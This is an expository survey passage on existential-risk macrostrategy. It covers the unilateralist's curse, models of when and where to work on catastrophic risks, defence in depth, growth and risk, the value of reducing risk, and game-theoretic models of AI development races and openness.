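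Scientists have sometimes paused risky research until they could discuss the dangers together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. National laws help less with a global problem, because the most optimistic country will probably have the most permissive law.

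It is also hard to say who should vote. If three people can carry out a project that affects millions, it seems wrong to ask only those three. Counting only those able to act also biases the vote towards action, because it leaves out everyone who never learned how to do the project because they thought it was a bad idea. But a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to take part. Bostrom and his co-authors leave these questions open.

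A requirement weaker than majority agreement can remove much of the risk. The digital minds essay gives the example of ten groups that each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful campaign. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. If careful checking by the groups and by outsiders cut each group's error rate to 3 percent, this would fall to 26 percent. It would fall by almost exactly the same amount if the error rate stayed at 10 percent but any two groups had to act together, and this rule would hardly ever stop a good campaign.

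### The record of people who acted alone

The paper itself raises the most awkward objection to the principle of conformity, which is that it is not at all clear the world would be better off if people had always followed it. Much of what people now regard as progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, who by this principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church and given up the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication embarrassing.

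They have several replies. People may remember successes better than failures. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public as well as the officials with access. Humanity may also have been lucky. Thousands of separate gambles on new ideas would not all succeed by chance, but if they were really one big bet on science and innovation, it is less surprising that the bet succeeded even though it was unwise.

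Their main reply is that the curse may have offset an opposite bias. If scholars in the past were far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Bostrom and his co-authors admit in the 2013 paper that if people are still too deferential, removing the curse on its own could make things worse. They suggest that the old bias has weakened in science, where people now win prizes for being original and first.

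*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the bias is as strong as ever, since people still conform to those around them, stay loyal to their own group and punish dissenters, if only by withholding funding and promotion. The essay adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm, because a general rule of deference would slow progress everywhere.

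Some of these examples don't fit the model, as one reader pointed out. The model assumes that everyone has the same goal and disagrees only about how to reach it. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals, so their disagreement with her was no evidence that she had misjudged anything. The same is partly true of Ellsberg, since many of those who kept quiet had helped to run the war. Semmelweis is a better example. He wanted doctors to wash their hands, and they presumably wanted their patients to live as much as he did.

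Other readers replied that technology has changed the stakes. If one person had not invented the machine gun, someone else would have soon after, but a future invention might end civilization. A critic answered that people in every age could have said this about their own inventions. But the past is a poor guide to this risk, because nobody could have learned from an experiment that ended civilization. The historical objection seems right for ordinary reversible projects, and the case for conformity is weak there, but it is much stronger where a mistake would be permanent.

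The 2013 paper also considers whether the principle would help the wrong people. A cartel of mafia bosses is easier to break up if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best, but a boss who followed the principle would consult the others first. The bosses are not acting for the common good, though they may believe they are. This is another reason to count the people affected by a decision, not only those in a position to make it.

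### Where institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. He doubts that one city would ever start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have learned to negotiate about such things. They would also share their estimates while negotiating.

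Armstrong also describes a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. Many other researchers are running similar searches, so by the paper's logic she should be wary of her own optimism. Armstrong thinks she should almost certainly pass the drug on anyway, because later testing exists to catch side effects. Similarly, it is good for society that entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas are in fact worthless.

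These cases limit the model more than they contradict it. The researcher cannot put the drug on the market by herself, and the entrepreneur cannot make anyone buy his product, so neither decides the outcome alone. The model applies more clearly when nobody else can reject the action afterwards. Armstrong lists three situations where this is often true: small risks of enormous harm, areas that governments regulate badly, and new technologies that they don't yet regulate at all. He thinks future AI belongs in all three categories. Lead in gasoline, for example, spread in the 1920s because governments had no effective means of controlling pollution. He also thinks large technology companies should take more care than small ones, since they can give a product to a huge number of people before anyone has time to object.

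### Rational agents and real people

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the more technical objection that the main result assumes each agent simply acts on her own judgment, which agents who are both rational and altruistic would not do.

Suppose three scientists must each decide whether to publish the same discovery. Beforehand, publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's private opinion is right 75 percent of the time. One of them thinks publication would be good. If the others follow their own opinions, her decision matters only when both of them think it would be bad. Two opinions against and one in favor leave a 25 percent chance that publication is good, so she should keep quiet. But if all three reason this way, nobody will publish. She then learns nothing from the others' silence and should go back to trusting her own opinion.

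The scientists can escape this circle if each one who favors publication publishes with some probability below one. With 15 scientists, the right probability is about 15 percent. They then publish a harmful discovery about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all follow their own opinions, but they also fail to publish a good discovery about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would give the wrong result in less than 2 percent of cases, so the scientists do much better by talking to each other than by each reasoning rationally alone.

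Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, had already proved that when identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is an equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by departing from it alone. He also noted that they might do better if they had different roles. In the example with 15 scientists, the random strategy is wrong about 30 percent of the time on average. Naming one scientist in advance to decide for everyone would cut this to 25 percent.

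Bostrom and his co-authors had recognized that ideal agents could correct for the curse, but the evidence suggests that people correct too little. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* compares several theories with the results of bargaining experiments from 1994, in which buyers had to allow for what a seller's acceptance would imply about an item's value. When ignoring this would lead them to bid too high, buyers bid 3.78 on average, while fully rational buyers would have bid about 3. They bid 0.74 instead of 1 when ignoring it would lead them to bid too low, and 2.03 instead of 2, almost exactly right, when it made no difference. So the buyers failed to think through what it would mean for their offer to succeed, rather than being too eager in general.

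*It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the curse in eight experiments with about 1,500 people. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often acted alone when this looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes held them back. Overall they acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

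In one of the games, a group must open one of two boxes, A or B, and only one contains a prize. Each player privately receives a hint pointing to one box and is told how reliable the hint is, from 51 to 100 percent. The group opens A unless somebody insists on B. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, published in July 2025, simulates this game with rules fitted to the experimental results. In groups of three with a small prize, simulated players insist on B when their hint is about 76 percent reliable, very close to the best threshold of 75. In groups of 50, they should wait for a hint that is about 97 percent reliable, but their threshold rises only to 77. The fitted rules imply that players barely adjust to the size of the group, though the simulation is not new evidence about people.

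These results also bear on the dispute about history. Lewis and his colleagues found that the fear of being responsible, one of the forces that might offset the curse, was usually too weak to do so. But players in a game with two boxes don't risk prison or the end of a career, as Ellsberg did, so the experiments probably understate how much holds people back in real life.

AI developers may have a different problem. The principle of conformity is meant for people who want the same thing, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers who release a system too early because each fears losing to the other. They would do this even if they agreed perfectly about the danger, so pooling their estimates would not stop them.

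### Shared mistakes

The model also assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which is rarely true. Scientists read the same journals, and officials rely on the same intelligence reports. "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2013) acknowledges that real agents' information overlaps and says that accounting for this would make the model far more complicated.

The table shows how the chance that the harmful project goes ahead changes with the correlation between the agents' errors, using the example with five agents and V = −1.

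| Correlation between errors | Any one agent can act | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| Complete | 16% | 16% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse, because five people who all think alike are no more likely to produce an outlier than one person is. They also make majority voting less effective as a remedy. If the errors are completely correlated, it makes no difference whether the group votes. The same would apply to a thousand copies of one AI model that all had the same flaw. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that majority voting can still help when errors are partly correlated, and in this example it is still much better than unilateral action at a correlation of 0.5.

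A reader of the LessWrong essay gave an example of how a majority can mislead. Suppose 90 percent of a population take their opinion from the same guru, while the other 10 percent follow many different teachers and all conclude that the guru is wrong. Someone who goes by the majority will side with the guru, but his followers' views amount to only one opinion, and the independent agreement of the others may be better evidence.

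This is a reason to defer to others in action rather than in belief. If people give up their own opinions whenever most others disagree, their votes are worth very little, like those of the drivers in Bostrom's festival example, who all followed the first two cars. The same reader recommended that people develop their own views but consult many different ones before doing anything important. That is harder than it sounds, because a group that disapproves of people acting alone will often disapprove of them disagreeing too.

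## Models of when to work on existential risk and on which problems

People who want to reduce existential risk have to choose which problem to work on and when. Several researchers at the institute modelled these choices, starting with Toby Ord, who argued that an hour of work can be worth many times more in one decade than in another.

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take, so they can target their work better if they wait.

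Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Ord wants people to work on setting the course first, because if a movement is training specialists when it needs generalists, it loses less the sooner somebody notices. Self-improvement is also more useful early, since someone who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than someone who gets it at 50. The same is true of work on growth. Money that earns a few percent a year will buy about twice as much labor in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent building the movement could produce a hundred later hours. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

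Ord adds a fourth reason to start early, which he calls serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. He is least sure about this reason because the business examples he knows of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. He guessed that specific research done immediately could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the field respectable, but he valued it mostly for its effect on later work. This advice assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey by the institute, the median expert gave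 a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050, so Ord expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how likely extra work is to solve a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that each problem takes a fixed amount of effort D to solve, and that any smaller amount achieves nothing.

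If people are this ignorant, D is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 10,000 and 100,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the difficulty, between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b. The chance that x units of effort are enough is the share of that range they cover:

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The chance that the next unit solves the problem is the slope of this curve:

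P′(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

Suppose a is 10 and b is 100,000, so that ln(b/a) is about 9.2. After 50 units of effort, one more unit has a 1/(50 × 9.2) chance of success, or about 0.2 percent. After 5,000 units, the chance is about 0.002 percent. Neglected problems look so attractive in the model because doubling the total effort always adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but takes 50 units in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

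Those chances are estimated before any work has started. If people have already spent 50 units and failed, they know that D is above 50, and the formula becomes 1/(x ln(b/x)). The next unit then has a 0.26 percent chance of success, compared with 0.0067 percent after 5,000 failed units. The chance is still far higher for the neglected problem, but by a factor of about 39 rather than 100, because failure has narrowed the range of possible values of D for the other problem.

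Cotton-Barratt found the same division by x with a different long-tailed distribution. The rule fails when people know more than it assumes. For example, a project that includes 1,000 units of routine work can't succeed after 50. A problem may also be impossible. The model also treats all effort as the same kind. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, instead models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget among them. Only effort on a good approach can bring success.

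To compare problems, people also need to know what a solution is worth. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a rough formula for the benefit of one extra dollar:

value per dollar ≈ pB / (R ln(y/z))

Here B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. The formula's three parts are scale (B), neglectedness (1/R) and tractability (the rest). These are also the three parts of the informal test that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours used to choose causes, though he hadn't set out to reproduce it.

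For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount so far. That gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. If the same chance required 10,000 times the amount so far, the benefit per dollar would only fall to $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of the difficulty. With the original difficulty but spending of $500 million a year, it would be $217. People can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a problem is and still get a usable answer, provided they are right that it is possible and might be easy.

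A whole research field should behave similarly, since its problems vary in difficulty and the easier ones tend to be solved first. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, in which researchers work on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the simulation it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few unsolved problems were left and the effort was concentrated on them. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction. The logarithmic rule seems to work best in the middle of a field's development.

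### AI soon or AI later

Cotton-Barratt used the rule to qualify Ord's advice. If a danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour is worth more. People in the 2040s can still prepare for a danger that arrives in 2060, but not for one that arrived in 2030.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years out ("later"). He asked colleagues at the institute for three ratios. Their median answers were that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives the value of work on the soon case relative to the later one:

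0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So work on the less likely case was worth about three times as much. But the answers to the three questions varied so much that the ratio ranges from about 0.12 with the least favorable answers to 153 with the most favorable.

This version assumes that work done now doesn't attract any other work. In a second version, both fields grow exponentially, and adding 1 percent to a field's total work keeps it 1 percent larger from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on the later problem is more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and that people were probably neglecting the case where AI arrives soon, partly because someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely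 event will probably look foolish afterwards.

These results are sensitive to the odds of early AI, which almost everyone in 2015 thought were low. With the other medians unchanged, the second version also favors the soon case once AI soon is more than a third as likely as AI later, or above 25 percent if we consider only those two cases. At even odds, the ratios are 15 in the first version and 3 in the second. The other medians are just as old, and the field has changed since, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But anyone who now expects advanced AI within a few years has a much stronger reason to work on it directly than Ord's readers had.

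A short deadline also weakens the case for growth. A movement that grows by 10 percent a year is about 17 times as large after 30 years, but only a third larger after three. Recruiting a student who needs six years of training does not help with a danger that arrives in five. The nearsightedness Ord describes also matters less, because people can already study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

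Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence assumes that safety research will go much faster once researchers can work with the finished system. If so, the best-targeted work may come in the last year or two, and it would make sense to keep some money and trained people free for that period. Ord's preference for flexible resources would then still apply, but on a much shorter schedule.

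### Three layers of defence

The rules so far compare one problem with another. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, asked where to intervene within a single problem. To kill everyone, a danger has to get past three layers of defence. People must fail to prevent a catastrophe, fail to respond before it becomes global, and then lack the resilience for at least some of them to survive and recover. The probability of extinction is

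p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 percent chance of escaping, a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe if it escapes, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone if it causes a catastrophe. The risk of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that risk, so planners should ask which one they can halve most cheaply. Counting percentage points is misleading, because taking one point off the 20 percent cuts the risk by a twentieth, while taking one off the 5 percent cuts it by a fifth.

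For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, since the damage is worldwide almost at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. For most other dangers, each layer has some cheap improvements that soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers, while a small one may be best spent on a single layer.

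They also sort dangers by how each gets past the layers, which separates events that people usually lump together. One nuclear war might start with a false alarm and kill everyone through a long winter without harvests. Another might grow out of a conventional war and leave survivors who never rebuild and later die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have handled. Better warning systems would help with the first war, and better diplomacy and recovery plans would help with the second.

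The formula is sound because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. The assumption that people can improve one layer without affecting the others is harder to defend. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. A shared weakness, such as a war that ends international cooperation, could damage all the layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognize both problems and recommend working on such underlying weaknesses, including those that could never cause extinction by themselves. Their model does not cover existential catastrophes that leave humanity alive.

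### Can faster growth lower the risk?

Getting richer might strengthen every layer. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* in 2019 as a summer research fellow at the institute, and later reworked the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world where the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If that risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast technology progresses. If it eventually falls, faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of survival is about 82 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance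 is about 90 percent. A civilization that stops advancing at a level with a risk of 0.1 percent a year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a lower chance of lasting longer.

This doesn't explain why the future should be safer than the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that with Aschenbrenner's earlier point that richer societies spend more on safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which some economists think pollution also follows.

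Long-run survival requires two conditions. A society that puts all of its additional wealth into safety must be able to lower the risk, and the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as consumption rises. In the main model, "quickly enough" means that no amount of consumption could raise a person's well-being above a certain ceiling. If the value falls more slowly, catastrophe is inevitable, and faster growth can make it happen sooner.

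In an illustrative simulation, existential risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a small gain for a decade of progress but would be very valuable if the future is long.

The result depends on all technologies speeding up together. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their own pace, faster growth can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. The model therefore doesn't undermine the case for developing protective technologies first, or show that pausing AI alone would be harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

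The model also assumes that governments choose the best policy, at least by the standards of people who discount the future. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that rivalry will lead countries to spend on risky technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the predicted fall in risk depends on humans staying in charge and being able to coordinate, which people who fear advanced AI doubt.

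Finally, the danger may be a step risk rather than a state risk. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth adds risk. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in a business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that this rate may be finite but stays positive as long as existing technology poses any risk. That rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but the safest rate could still be lower than today's.

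### What is a safer century worth?

Macrostrategists usually take it for granted that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that this can't be taken for granted, especially if the risk is high. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord finds that the value is "large, but not overwhelming" and asks what would have to be true for it to become vast.

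Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same future again, so

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

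Eliminating all of this century's risk without changing any later risk raises the expected value of the future from V to v + V. The gain is v, one century of value, whatever r is. If r is 20 percent, eliminating it adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of v. If r is 1 percent, eliminating it adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 100v, which is also a gain of v.

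Bostrom's 2003 argument assumed that a civilization that survived could last for billions of years. Thorstad considers a model in which survivors face the same risk every century. If that risk is 20 percent, their chance of lasting another 100 centuries is about two in ten billion. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth only a trillionth of that, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

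He tries to defend the usual view by changing the assumptions. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. When value doesn't grow, even a 10 percent cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century. In all these versions, the same proportional cut is worth more when the starting risk is lower, so claiming that humanity is in great danger weakens the case for reducing that danger.

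The best reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk falls and the future is long. Thorstad works out what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would then be worth, if the risk is 20 percent per century until the perils end:

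| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how that would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Some countries already hold more than 5 percent of the world's population, so a single world state would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as each of them does.

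Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, compared with one in six from all causes.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils. He objects that risk comes from consumption in the early version, while the dangers people fear come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they have answered his criticism with their newer model, in which technology itself raises the risk. They answer less fully his other objection, that governments will underfund safety because each would prefer the others to pay for it, and they accept that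 bad enough policy could reverse their result.

However, Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the argument that many people at the institute would have put first, which is that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for the paper. But if AI did this within the present century and left a risk of 0.01 percent per century, the same 10 percent cut would be worth about 200 centuries by his formula. Even at a one in ten chance of this happening, the cut would be worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model. That calculation relies on a small chance of a very long future, so it is open to the same objection as Pascal's mugging. It also requires the risk to stay extremely low for thousands of centuries after AI arrives, and nobody has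 shown that a single authority could manage that.

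## Two papers on AI races and open research

AI can end the time of perils only if people survive its arrival, and developers who fear losing to a rival may take less care over safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to model the size of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, developers can take too little care even if they all judge the danger correctly, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on someone misjudging it.

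### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

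Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully cautious rival, however capable. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for a capability gap of only a tenth of the range.

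Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start out completely safe. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. So the team cuts its safety, and its rival does the same. They stop at s = 0.5, where winning is worth half as much and the gain and loss from a further cut would both be 0.005. In this Nash equilibrium, each team still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

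Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose s = µ/(en), capped in this and the other two cases at 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.4. Losing to the leader gives it 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far.

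The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger increases with enmity and usually with the number of teams. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, the danger falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

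Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk. Once everyone's capability is public, two strong teams may find they are almost level and both drop their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. In the model, total ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the danger is 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information.

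"Racing to the Precipice" recommends merging teams, building trust and sharing technology. It also suggests that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, although secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### How later models change the results

The 2013 model is highly simplified. Teams choose their level of safety once, and can't react to each other during the race or learn more about safety by waiting. The team with the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other.

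*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. This changes the result about information. Total ignorance is still the safest case, but public information is now safer than private information unless small leads are decisive. In the paper's main example, public and private information are about equally dangerous when a lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, cutting corners gains a team too little, and a team that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

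Their historical examples suggest that public information could either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Accurate public information might have prevented that buildup. However, the launch of Sputnik, which everyone could see, made the United States hurry because the country was close behind.

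The case for transparency is stronger when a model lets firms react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. They risk a shared disaster whenever the leading system gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, each slows down out of self-interest, because a disaster would end its profits too. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can then build a larger lead before the other responds.

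Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that states could pause out of self-interest if they thought losing control of AI would be bad enough. They present this as a departure from the 2013 model because they let a catastrophe be much worse than losing. The older model can represent the same preferences with a low enmity, so the difference is smaller than it looks. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −9, rescaling the payoffs gives an enmity of 0.1. Their model is more original in its treatment of the case where the leader wants to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

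The finding that more competitors mean more danger has held up better. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and shift towards speed as more firms enter. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

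*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes another remedy, in which the leader shares some technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out. In the paper's model, the leader gains from this deal if its lead is clear enough.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people. Participants who were behind in a simple race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development, much as weaker teams are in the 2013 model when each team knows only its own capability. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, which the model doesn't allow.

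### Bostrom's argument about openness

If a narrow lead makes the leader careless, anything that helps rivals catch up could be dangerous. Bostrom discussed this concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical.

In the short term, he thought openness was probably good. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people benefit. He expected faster progress in AI to do more good than harm over this period, for example by reducing the 1.2 million deaths a year in road accidents. Companies might invest less if they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves, so a rule forcing everyone to publish could speed up research or slow it down. A single laboratory publishing more would probably speed it up. Companies also have selfish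 reasons to publish, since it helps them attract talented researchers who want to build a reputation.

Bostrom's long-term worry is about the last stage before superintelligence. Developers might be able to design some of the controls only once the rest of the system works, and this might take six months. A developer with a long lead could stop and do the work. If everyone had the same algorithms, many groups would be close behind, and at least one would probably go ahead without the controls. The same problem would arise if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. This is why he wanted the leader to have a large margin.

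His verdict depends on what developers are open about:

- Source code and science: publishing them is good in the short term but may later tighten the race.
- Data: the effects are similar, with added concerns about privacy. Many datasets are useful for only one application, so releasing them does little for AI research in general.
- Safety methods: sharing them is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
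- Capabilities and expected progress: openness helps society prepare but may make the race worse, as in the 2013 model.
- Goals and governance: openness is generally good because it builds trust and favors projects that many people can support.

Bostrom also considered being open early and secretive later. Early openness has smaller drawbacks, because the ideas would have spread anyway before the final stage. But a laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI.

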